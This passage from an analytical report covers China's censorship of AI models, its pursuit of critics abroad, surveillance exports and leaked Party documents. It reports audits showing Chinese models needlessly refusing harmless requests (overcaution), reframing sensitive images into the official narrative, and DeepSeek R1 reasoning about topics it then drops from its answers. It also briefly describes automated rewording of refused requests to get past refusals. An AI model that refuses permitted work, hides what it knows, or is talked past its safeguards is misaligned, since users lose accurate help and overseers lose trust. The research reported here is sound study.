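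The standard also requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer everything else. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, companies need a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. Testers draw 300 from each, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. Companies must also keep a list of banned keywords covering 17 of the risk types and update it weekly.

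The limit on unnecessary refusals is some evidence that Beijing wants useful AI as well as censorship, because a government that cared only about suppressing content would have no reason to fault a model for refusing too much. The 2023 measures also place equal emphasis on development and security. But the limit gives companies a reason to train models to answer politically sensitive questions with the official line, which may suit the Party better than a refusal.

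Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft the standard. According to the introduction to the English translation, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the state may be unable to fully enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Where censorship enters a model

Companies can censor a model at several stages, starting with the training data, the text from which it learns. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website, a company has to check a sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company cannot use the source. A foreign newspaper that often covers Chinese politics could easily fail this test. After collecting the text, the company checks each source again and filters what is left with keywords, software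 and human spot checks. Older censorship also affects the data, because posts about many protests disappeared from the Chinese internet long before anyone trained a model on it.

The next stage is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that shapes how the model answers. Workers label examples of safe and unsafe answers, a reviewer approves each label, and the company trains the model on the results. The company can also add filters that block certain questions before they reach the finished model, or certain answers before they reach the user. In their tests, Pan and Xu found that services acted against whole conversations and accounts as well as single answers.

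The regulator has pushed companies to work on several of these stages. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". It then reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies, including 360, had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

The stage at which a Chinese model is censored affects whether the censorship remains when people use it outside its maker's own service. Filters work only on the company's servers. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and many Chinese companies publish these for download. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that traced censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model to its weights. Someone who runs R1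 on their own computer therefore avoids the company's filters but still gets a censored model.

### Refusals and missing answers

Hard censorship is a model's refusal to answer, and soft censorship is an answer that evades the question, omits important facts or reframes them. Pan and Xu measured both by asking four Chinese models and five foreign ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, with each question asked in 100 separate conversations. They took the topics from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages.

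When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models, all American, refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models.

Some of these inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model said that the government manages the internet according to law. Other answers were made up, such as a Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A model that had never learned about Liu might make the same mistake, so an inaccurate answer is weaker evidence of deliberate censorship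 than a refusal.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, distinguished suppression from ignorance in R1 by comparing its final answers with the chain of reasoning it writes out first. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed elsewhere. Four requests produced an error message and eight a blank reply, so only 1.9% were blocked outright. In another 72 cases (11.1%), the reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords, so R1 had at least recognised the topic before omitting it.

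Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the two DeepSeek results, 36% refused in one and 1.9% blocked in the other. Pan and Xu counted polite apologies as refusals, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as hard censorship, so an apology that did not name the topic would have been among their 72. Qiu and colleagues' topics were also milder on average, and included many social and economic stories. Neither percentage shows how often an ordinary user meets censorship, because both teams chose topics they knew to be sensitive.

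Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared its answers with R1's. R1's answers more often lacked words such as "transparency" and "objective", and on broad topics they used words common in the People's Daily, such as "innovation", more often. This is suggestive, but the two models' wording may differ for reasons unrelated to politics.

### From refusal to the official version

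Newer models may reframe sensitive topics more often instead of refusing to discuss them. In an August 2026 study with 21,708 trials, Yang and colleagues tested nine downloadable models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. They asked in Chinese and English about 200 images, including pictures of the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989 and of detention sites in Xinjiang. They used two AI models to assess whether each answer advanced the government's official account, and three human experts checked 200 of the answers.

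The Chinese models gave the official account of sensitive images 18.4% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the two foreign models. On less sensitive images, the rates were 3.5% and 0.4%. Most of the slanted answers replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one, describing a detention site as a vocational training centre, for example, or tanks on a Beijing avenue as a military parade. When the researchers named the subject in text, without an image, the models gave the official account 36.5% of the time and refused to answer 25% of the time.

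The clearest change was across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, released between August 2024 and November 2025. The share of answers that gave the official account rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and finally 33%. Refusals fell from 9% to 5.4% and 2%, then rose to 4.6%. This pattern fits companies responding to limits on refusals, and an earlier technical document, also translated by CSET, had already called for a bank of questions to test refusals. But Yang and colleagues did not examine why the models changed. The four models come from one company and differ in size, and the newest also has a different design.

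The size of the gap between Chinese and foreign models is also uncertain. Official framing was 3.2 times as common in the Chinese models according to one AI judge and 1.6 times as common according to the other. With only nine models, the difference between Chinese and foreign models was not statistically significant. Both judges missed more than half of the cases that the human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

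Reframing is harder to notice than refusal. A user who gets an apology knows that the subject is sensitive and can look elsewhere, but three fluent paragraphs about a training centre give no such warning. Reframing is also harder to count. Yang and colleagues found that searching for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of refusals but under 5% of slanted answers.

### Criticism and collective action

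The topics a government censors are better evidence of its motives than the amount it censors. In studies published in 2013 and 2014, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese social media censors often left up harsh criticism of the government. The censors were much more likely to remove posts that could help people act together, whether or not those posts opposed the government.

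Scholars explain this pattern by how each kind of speech affects the leaders. Complaints help them find corrupt officials and failed policies, which is hard for a government without free elections. Organising threatens them because people who hate the government usually stay at home until they expect others to join them, and a post telling thousands of people where to meet can change that expectation in an afternoon.

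Language models partly follow a similar pattern. In Pan and Xu's supplementary analysis, BaiChuan most often refused questions about democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, then religious groups such as Falun Gong, then Taiwan and Hong Kong. It seldom refused questions about leaders, policies or historical events, and the other Chinese models were similar. Pan and Xu class "Please tell me about Xi Jinping" as one of their less sensitive questions, because the Party has published an official account that a model can repeat. The most heavily censored subjects mostly involve people who have organised, or might organise, outside the Party's control.

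*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly in September. The researchers wrote requests from an imaginary citizen who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests were split evenly between expressing an opinion and organising other people, and between supporting and opposing the government. Each request was set in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, with only the city names and the word for the government changed. The researchers put the 216 requests to ten models, including four leading Chinese ones: DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen.

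In English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign country and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it directed the user to official channels instead.

The models' refusal rates, averaged across the three settings, also depended on the kind of activity:

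| Request | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused 53.7% of requests to help organise people in support of the government, but only 41.7% of requests to help criticise it. A general tendency to refuse organising requests can't explain much of this, because organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points when the activity had nothing to do with politics. King, Pan and Roberts's finding therefore holds for these models, at least as a matter of degree.

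But the models are less tolerant of criticism than the old finding suggests. They refused more than 40% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Three of the four models completed a separate task of classifying the requests, and 95% of the time they correctly labelled criticism as not organising.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising raised refusals by 29 percentage points, compared with 27 in English. The difference between requests about China and requests about other countries was much smaller. In Chinese, the models also evaded the request without openly refusing in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals in English would miss most of this soft censorship.

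### How much of this is the Party's choice?

Companies train the models, so some of the censorship's breadth may come from their caution. A company risks punishment for one forbidden answer and loses little from a needless refusal. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, perhaps because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. No official is likely to have wanted that. Such caution could also explain why models reject so much harmless criticism. The Party is still responsible for the penalties that make companies cautious, but the extra censorship is poor evidence of what its leaders want.

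Censored training text is another possible cause. If it were the only cause, Chinese models should censor much more in Chinese than in English, because English text covers the same events more freely. Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered much less than the model's country of origin. Yang and colleagues found a larger language effect. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an official framing, and the odds rose for every model, including the foreign ones, so they do not rule out the training text as a cause. R1's reasoning is better evidence of another cause, since a gap in the training text would not make a model discuss a topic and then drop it.

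Chinese models might also be cautious in general. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But with only eight models, a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and it vanished when the researchers left out two American models. The American models also refused 23% of the citizen's requests about China and none of those about another country. Comparisons of overall refusal rates are therefore weak evidence, and the experiments that change one detail at a time within the same model deserve more weight.

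None of the audits proves that the 2023 rules caused the censorship. Pan and Xu's study included only one Chinese model from before the rules took effect, ChatGLM. It refused much less often than the others, but it came out of academic research, which may explain the difference. The regulator's account of making companies change their models is more direct evidence that state pressure matters.

A focus on organising, and on China rather than politics in general, fits the insecurity reading. The unlimited-control reading can explain the refusal of ordinary criticism and the standard's requirement that answers conform to "mainstream perception". It would also predict some extra attention to organisers, since any government that wants total control would dislike independent groups. If the whole pattern has a probability of 0.8 under the insecurity reading and 0.6 under the unlimited-control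 reading, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and a 50% belief in the unlimited-control reading falls to 43%.

That fall is probably too large for anyone who already knows the earlier research on social media. The two findings are not independent, because companies that learned from the same regulator what to delete from websites would naturally teach their models to avoid the same things.

### Users outside China

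The 2023 measures do not apply to people who use Chinese models abroad, but much of the censorship reaches them anyway. Yang and colleagues ran all nine models in their study from published weights, so the slanted answers they found came from training rather than a company's filters. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies may build products on Chinese models and spread the censorship without realising it. Foreign developers have good reasons to adopt the models because, as ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* observed early on, the restrictions didn't make them useless for other work.

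Determined users can often get around a refusal. Liu and colleagues took a separate set of requests for help with authoritarian politics and used software to reword each refused request up to 64 times. In preliminary results, the Chinese models eventually helped with 74.5% of the requests they had first refused in English. Few people would try that hard, and rewording a question does not help someone who never realises the answer was slanted.

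It is less clear whether anyone in China intends to influence foreigners through these models. A company may export a censored model because training a second one would cost more. Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, suspects deliberate propaganda. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English, and one Qwen model and Kimi also did slightly worse in English. Ko says this suggests deliberate tuning for English-speaking audiences.

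The evidence for that is thin. The Qwen model and Kimi each differed by a single question. Ko did most of the scoring and failed any answer that did not acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. The Chinese questions were in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese text. Yang and colleagues used the mainland's simplified characters and a much larger set of questions, and found that every model they tested used more official framing in Chinese.

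Foreign models can also give Chinese speakers abroad the Party's version of events. The two non-Chinese models in Yang and colleagues' study gave official framings 1.6% of the time in English and 6.4% in Chinese. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) found signs of Chinese censorship in every model they tested, and warned that it exposes the diaspora to manipulation that would once have harmed mainly people in China. A study in *Nature*, reported by Fortune (2026), examined millions of Chinese-language documents in a public dataset to learn how Chinese propaganda enters training data. Fortune notes that the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

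These audits measured what models write but not what foreign readers came to believe. Pan and Xu expect the effect on beliefs to depend on who is asking. Someone who already knows what happened in Beijing in 1989 may ask a chatbot about it only to test the censorship, while a student who has never heard of it may accept the answer.

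## Pursuit of critics abroad and exports of surveillance technology

The Party deliberately pursues its critics in other countries. Researchers call a state's efforts to silence or punish people outside its borders transnational repression. Because this pursuit is deliberate, it is the most direct evidence on whether a party that controls its own citizens also wants to control people elsewhere. Censorship by Chinese models is less direct evidence, since it may spread abroad without anyone in Beijing planning it.

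### What the counts include

Freedom House, an American nonprofit that monitors political rights, keeps the most complete database of transnational repression. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan's *Collaboration and Resistance* (2026) reports 126 new incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, by 54 governments. China was behind 319 of the total, or 23%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* (2026). Next were Turkey with 160, Russia with 100 and Tajikistan with 94.

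The database includes only direct, physical acts. Freedom House's *Transnational Repression* (2022) defines these as killings, assaults, forced returns, disappearances, and detentions of more than 12 hours at the home government's request. Researchers collect cases from public sources, grade each source from 0 to 3, and leave out those graded 0. They also grade their confidence that the home government was responsible, giving one point each for a known campaign against the person or their group, a clear political motive on the state's part, and a clear means of carrying out the act.

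These rules leave out threatening phone calls, hacking and cancelled passports. Freedom House also thinks it records only a small fraction of the physical cases. A government that silences exiles by visiting their parents will look milder in this data than one that kidnaps them, so nobody knows China's share of all transnational repression.

A single event can also change the totals substantially. Freedom House's previous update, *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression*, attributed 272 of 1,219 incidents to China. China's count has since risen by 47, probably mostly because Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China in February 2025. The worldwide total rose by 156, but only 126 incidents took place in 2025, so the researchers must also have added about 30 older cases. The difference between the two updates therefore doesn't reliably show whether China is engaging in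 transnational repression more often.

Other governments on the list show that a state can pursue its exiles without wanting to rule anyone else's citizens. Tajikistan, with about 10 million people, has roughly 40 times as many incidents per head as China, and Turkmenistan has 60 incidents. Neither country could hope to dominate its region, let alone the world.

### Pressure on relatives

*China Targets* (2025), an investigation led by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), documents the quieter methods used against critics abroad. Reporters from ICIJ and its partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said police or state security officers had intimidated or interrogated their relatives. Sixty believed someone had followed or spied on them, 27 described online smear campaigns, and 19 had received suspicious messages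 or experienced hacking attempts. Because the reporters sought out people who had been targeted, these figures show which methods are common among known cases but not how many exiles have been targeted.

Jiang Shengda, a Beijing-born artist, leads a small group of activists in France. He was about to address a rally in Paris during Xi's visit in May 2024 when his mother called from Beijing. He guessed that police were making her call and did not answer. He later learned that officers had ordered his father to meet them in the middle of the night and warned him that it would be hard to overlook anything that embarrassed "the big leader". Jiang says that some members left the group after police visited their families.

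A leaked 2013 presentation from the police in Tekes, a county in Xinjiang, lists 18 ways to control people whom the state considers a threat. One, called "emotional influence of kinship", is to have parents, children or wives talk the person out of activism. Others include cutting off a target's income, sowing mistrust among associates and stopping activists abroad from coming home. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that officers had used similar methods on the people it interviewed.

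China's embassy in Washington denies all this, saying there is "no such thing" as reaching across borders to target dissidents. The denial is hard to believe because ICIJ also had calls and messages between 11 security officers and nine people overseas, as well as secretly recorded interrogations.

### Interpol notices and Hong Kong's bounties

Interpol, the international police organisation, circulates "red notices", which are requests to police worldwide to find and detain a wanted person. ICIJ found that China had used them against dissidents, businesspeople and Uyghur advocates, in apparent violation of Interpol's rules. Vetting is weak because a task force of 45 people reviews more than 10,000 notices a year. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan counted 11 detentions or deportations linked to Interpol in 2025, none of them attributed to China, according to ICIJ's *‘Escalating efforts’*.

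China may need Interpol less where it can pressure a government directly. Thailand returned the 40 Uyghurs even though other countries had offered to take them, and its deputy foreign minister said that doing so helped the country avoid "retaliation from China". In 2026 Malaysia held Abdulhakim Idris, an American citizen who runs a Uyghur research centre, for more than 15 hours and then deported him. He had come to launch a book about the repression of Uyghurs. He blames pressure from Beijing.

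In July 2023, Hong Kong police publicly offered HK$1 million (about $128,000) for information leading to the capture of each of eight exiles, and they added five more names that December, according to Amnesty International's *Hong Kong* (2023). They added another six on Christmas Eve 2024. In July 2025 they announced the largest round, with warrants for 19 people over an unofficial "Hong Kong Parliament", according to The Star's *Hong Kong issues arrest warrants for 19 overseas activists* (2025). Four of the 19 were already on the list. The other 15, with rewards of HK$200,000 each, brought the total to 34, according to Probe International's *Foreign Interference* (2025).

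The rewards work mainly by frightening activists abroad, rather than by getting them captured and sent back. Carmen Lau, a former district councillor who lives near London, told ICIJ that five of her neighbours had received an anonymous letter encouraging them to hand her to the Chinese embassy and collect the reward. Hong Kong's government says it does not send anonymous letters, but its police questioned her aunt and uncle for about five hours, two days after she joined a protest in London.

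Critics abroad can be targeted even if they are foreign citizens. JURIST's *Hong Kong escalates pressure on overseas activists with passport cancellations, financial bans* (2025) names an Australian academic, Chongyi Feng, and an American citizen, Gong Sasha, among those targeted. Both were born in China. Hong Kong's national security law also covers acts committed anywhere in the world by people who have never lived in the city, but police have used it abroad almost entirely against people with roots in Hong Kong or mainland China.

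### Police stations, spies and hackers

In 2022 the rights group Safeguard Defenders revealed that Chinese business associations and community groups in dozens of cities were secretly helping China's police monitor the diaspora. Beijing said volunteers ran the groups' centres to help people with paperwork such as driving licences. Both accounts could be true, because an office that renews licences can also be used to find people. In December 2024 Chen Jinping pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to act as an illegal agent of China by helping to run one of these centres in Manhattan's Chinatown.

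Peter Wai, a British border officer, used a government computer to look up people of interest to Hong Kong's authorities. A jury convicted him and Bill Yuen, a retired Hong Kong police superintendent, of assisting a foreign intelligence service, and a judge jailed both in June 2026. Their targets included the exiled lawmaker Nathan Law, according to the Associated Press' *UK border official and former Hong Kong cop jailed for spying* (2026). Prosecutors said the two men also gathered information on British politicians critical of China.

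Convictions like these are rare because most of the people giving orders are in China. Dutch prosecutors looked into 24 reports of harassment and concluded in 2020 that this prevented them from bringing charges. In 2023, American prosecutors charged a group of Chinese police officers with using fake accounts to harass dissidents, but had little prospect of arresting them.

Hackers can target critics from another country. They attacked Jiang's art website dozens of times, and Google warned him that hackers working for a government were trying to steal his passwords. After *China Targets* came out, people posing as ICIJ reporters approached journalists, Taiwanese officials and human rights advocates for sensitive information. ICIJ (2026) and Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, traced the attacks to an espionage campaign sponsored by Beijing, and a justice ministry investigation supported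 their finding.

### What users asked ChatGPT for

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but some people there use it through virtual private networks. The company has banned accounts that it links to the Chinese state. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user who wanted help proposing software that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Another wanted promotional material for a tool to search foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used either product.

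OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes someone associated with Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The progress reports described 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others, thousands of fake accounts, and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. Operators spread false news of a dissident's death, tried to get dissidents' accounts restricted by complaining to platforms about their posts, and once posed as American immigration officials to warn someone that their public statements were illegal.

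Officials reporting on their own work have reason to exaggerate. OpenAI also has a stake in the subject, since it competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for what it calls "democratic AI". But its investigators matched some of the claims to public evidence. Fake obituaries and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian had spread online in August 2023, as the user described, and a rare hashtag from one of the reports appeared on several platforms.

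Most of the posts drew little engagement. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments. Harassing individuals may have worked better. The user's reports mention dissidents who posted less or stopped altogether, although OpenAI found that three of the targeted accounts were still active.

### Who the targets are

The people ICIJ interviewed were mainly dissidents from mainland China and Hong Kong, Uyghurs, Tibetans and Taiwanese. Nearly everyone in Freedom House's records for China also has a connection with the country. But Freedom House defines transnational repression as targeting people who share a national connection with the state, so its records don't show how often the Party targets other foreigners. If Beijing threatened a Swedish professor with no such connection, the threat would not count. The Congressional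 Research Service notes that experts disagree about whether to keep this restriction.

A 2004 police textbook from Guangdong, obtained by ICIJ, is better evidence that the Party's main concern is its own diaspora. It teaches domestic security officers to do "overseas research" on people and organisations that plot, direct or pay for activities endangering stability in China, and it distinguishes this from foreign intelligence work. The officers who pursue exiles therefore belong to the system that watches dissidents at home, and they use its methods. OpenAI's material, unlike Freedom House's, was not limited by nationality, and there too the user focused mainly on domestic targets and Chinese critics of the Party around the world.

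The Party has some reason to worry about exiles, which supports the insecurity reading. Sun Yat-sen raised money and followers abroad for the 1911 revolution that ended China's last dynasty. After 1989, activists who had fled the Tiananmen crackdown set up organisations in New York, Paris and other cities. According to Katja Drinhausen of MERICS, the authorities decided they wanted those groups "quiet and gone". More recently, Li Ying, an artist in Italy known online as Teacher Li, gained 1.9 million followers by posting protest news that censors were deleting in China. Both ICIJ and OpenAI mention him in their reporting.

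But many targets are much less influential than Li. Nuria Zyden, a Uyghur who works in Dublin, attended a Uyghur conference in Sarajevo and then heard from her mother for the first time in ten years, in a call that an official had evidently arranged. Emile Dirks of Citizen Lab says that Xi tolerates no opposition, "however small or weak". Michael Kovrig, a Canadian former diplomat, thinks that the Party's nature has not changed but its capabilities have: "They can do more, so they do more." This is close to a definition of the unlimited-control reading, and it fits the growth of online harassment, which takes few resources. But a frightened government would also use methods that take few resources, and it might be unable to tell in advance which exile will become as influential as Li.

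The Chinese Communist Party's pursuit of exiles is weak evidence of how it would act abroad with superintelligent AI, because it would pursue them whether it wanted to rule the world or only to stay in power in Beijing. Tajikistan's government also pursues exiles, and it presumably wants only to stay in power at home.

### Foreign politicians, scholars and companies

Pressure on people with no Chinese background is more informative. China detained Kovrig from 2018 to 2021, apparently because Canada had arrested an executive of the technology company Huawei. In March 2021 Beijing sanctioned members of the European Parliament, the researcher Adrian Zenz and MERICS after the European Union had punished Chinese officials over Xinjiang. That month, Chinese shopping apps removed the Swedish clothing company H&M, which had expressed concern about forced labour in the region's cotton industry. In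 2024 American prosecutors charged seven hackers over a long campaign, run for China's state security ministry, that targeted members of an international alliance of legislators critical of Beijing, among others.

The user in OpenAI's February report asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign accused Takaichi of far-right links and tried to stir up anger about immigration, living costs and American tariffs. It had almost no audience, and some of its videos had four views or fewer.

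In these cases Beijing was responding to something foreigners had done or said about China, usually about its treatment of its own people. It did not try to govern them, but it tried to deter criticism anywhere in the world, so the control the Party seeks extends beyond its own citizens. An American or Japanese critic is far harder to punish than a Uyghur whose mother lives in Kashgar, and the Party's restraint towards such foreigners may be due more to weak leverage than to weak ambition. Thailand, which depends on Chinese trade and investment, was more obliging. If superintelligent AI gave China that kind of leverage over every country, people everywhere might lose the freedom to criticise the Party, even if China conquered no one.

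Other campaigns have been unrelated to criticism. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts. The first posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private company that had provincial governments as clients. The second attacked American tariffs and seemed to belong to a network that spread false stories about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI compares this with a 2022 campaign against Lynas, an Australian mining company whose plan to process rare earths in Texas threatened China's dominance of the market. The posts about AI appear to have had little effect.

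These operations are attempts to weaken a competitor, and other countries make them too. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, concerns Russia and Iran. Still, China's operations show that the state's covert work abroad now extends beyond protecting the Party from its critics.

Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to the Party wanting to control other countries, rather than just to protect its rule and compete for advantage. If its pressure on foreigners had a probability of 0.9 if it wanted control and 0.7 if it didn't, that 20% should rise to about 24%. Rivalry and sensitivity to criticism explain most of what Beijing has done. A campaign to install a friendly government in a distant country that had neither criticised China nor competed with it would be much stronger evidence that the Party wants control.

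### Who buys Chinese surveillance

Selling surveillance technology differs from pursuing critics abroad because the buyer is usually a government that asked for it. Chinese companies sell internet filters, as well as cameras, facial recognition and police control centres in packages called "safe cities". Geedge Networks, the company working on political risk scores, has supplied filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, according to its leaked files.

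Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), the best-known count, found AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 63 countries. Huawei alone supplied at least 50, and American companies supplied 32. About half of the world's advanced democracies were using some form of AI surveillance, so a country that buys it is not necessarily a dictatorship or a Chinese client. Sheena Greitens's *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) counted more than 80 countries with Chinese policing and surveillance platforms. She argues that the exports reflect conditions in the buying countries, such as crime, as well as Beijing's ambitions.

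Governments also want surveillance tools whose market China does not dominate, such as commercial spyware. The Congressional Research Service cites an American intelligence estimate that at least 74 countries bought spyware from private companies between 2011 and 2023. The most notorious seller, NSO Group, is Israeli.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists as *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. It found no such bias in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. These foreign purchases resemble those of the Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition after protests.

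The buyers' political institutions also tended to deteriorate at about the time of these purchases. The technology may not have caused this, since a ruler already planning a crackdown would both buy cameras and weaken the courts. But good surveillance probably makes such a crackdown easier. If so, Chinese companies are helping other autocrats stay in power, whether or not Beijing intends it.

Commercial motives explain a good deal of this trade. *AI-tocracy* found a rise in exports, as one would expect from companies with a tested product and a limited domestic market. The Chinese state helps with loans and diplomacy, and it benefits when other governments share its views on policing and the internet. But a government that buys cameras to watch its own opposition controls that surveillance itself. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan officials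 spy on the opposition politician Bobi Wine. The newspaper found no evidence that Beijing had directed the work or that Huawei's executives in China knew of it, and Huawei denied the story.

If Beijing secretly used the systems it sold, that would be stronger evidence that it wants to control the buyers. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which China had built and equipped, had sent their data to Shanghai every night for five years. China called the story absurd. If the story is true, Beijing was spying on friendly governments, as other great powers do, and had learned that supplying a building's equipment made it easy to spy on the people inside. Cameras and filters that need Chinese engineers and software updates could offer similar access, and might also let Beijing threaten to switch them off. Even if China first sold them only for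 profit, that access could become much more valuable to a government with AI able to read everything it collected.

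## What the Party says it fears and wants

Whether Beijing would ever use that access depends on what its leaders want, and they have written a great deal about that. Leaked internal speeches and documents are better evidence than statements written for publication, because leaders would tell foreigners that China has no wish to dominate anyone whether or not it was true. Internal speeches can still mislead, since a leader who tells officials that enemies are everywhere may believe it or may just want them to work harder.

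### The lessons of 1989 and the Soviet collapse

On 9 June 1989, days after troops cleared Tiananmen Square, Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, spoke to the commanders who had enforced martial law. He said the protest organisers had wanted to overthrow the Party and set up a bourgeois republic dependent on the West. He also said the Party's biggest mistake of the past ten years had been in education, above all political education. In effect, he was describing the uprising as a loss of control over ideas, made worse by foreigners.

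The Soviet Union fell apart two and a half years later, and Party researchers spent more than a decade studying why. David Shambaugh, an American political scientist, describes their work in *China's Communist Party* (2008). Early explanations tended to blame Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and Western subversion. Later ones gave more weight to a stagnant economy, a rigid party, discontent among national minorities, and the cost of competing with the United States. If Gorbachev's openness destroyed the Soviet party, the Chinese Communist Party should tighten control, but if rigidity did, it should adapt. The cost of the Cold War is a reason to avoid a global struggle.

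Xi Jinping has mostly favoured the first explanation. In December 2012, weeks after becoming general secretary, he told officials in Guangdong that the Soviet party fell because its members had lost their convictions and it no longer controlled the army. At the end, he said, "nobody was man enough to stand up and resist". The Party did not publish these remarks, but they leaked early the next year.

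The leak supports the insecurity reading and shows that Xi was specifically worried about officials and soldiers who would not defend the Party when it was in trouble. Purges and political training might address that danger, but street cameras do little about it.

### Document No. 9

In April 2013 the Party's General Office sent officials a confidential circular about ideology, now generally known as Document No. 9. ChinaFile published a translation later that year. The circular warned officials against people who promoted seven things:

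- constitutional democracy, including the separation of powers and independent courts
- "universal values"
- civil society
- neoliberal economics
- a press free of Party control
- "historical nihilism", meaning criticism of the Party's official history
- doubts about whether China's reforms were still socialist

The leadership blamed "Western anti-China forces" and dissidents in China for spreading these ideas, and told officials to tighten their control of the media. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced Gao Yu, a 71-year-old journalist, to seven years in prison for leaking the document. A higher court later cut the sentence to five years and allowed Gao to serve it outside prison because of illness.

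Since the leaders wrote this document for their own officials and tried to keep it secret, they probably meant it. They also presented the seven ideas as threats to the Party's rule, as the insecurity reading would predict. But there had been no recent uprising, and some of the people the document was aimed at were professors who lectured on judicial independence. Defeating an armed group can end the threat it poses, but a government that fears the idea of a free press has to keep censoring for as long as free newspapers exist anywhere. Its controls may therefore look much like those of a government that wants as much control as possible.

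### A doctrine that covers almost everything

Xi gave these worries a formal structure in April 2014, when he introduced the "overall national security outlook", or comprehensive national security. It originally covered 11 fields, from military and economic security to culture and the environment. Officials have since added others, including biosecurity, outer space, the deep sea and AI. Political security ranks first, and Party writers define it as the safety of the Party's leadership and the socialist system.

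The government repeated this order in its May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*. One heading calls for putting political security first. In the chapter on concrete tasks, protecting the Party's hold on government comes before people's well-being, economic development and the defence of territory. (Another heading describes the security of the people as the purpose of the whole doctrine.)

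Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency and secret police, is one of the doctrine's chief promoters. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, Chen looks back on the doctrine's first ten years and counts Hong Kong's 2020 national security law among its main achievements. He wants more technological self-reliance and better ways to counter foreign sanctions. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, Chen (2026) describes "maintaining a mindset of vigilance in times of stability" as part of a major principle of Party government.

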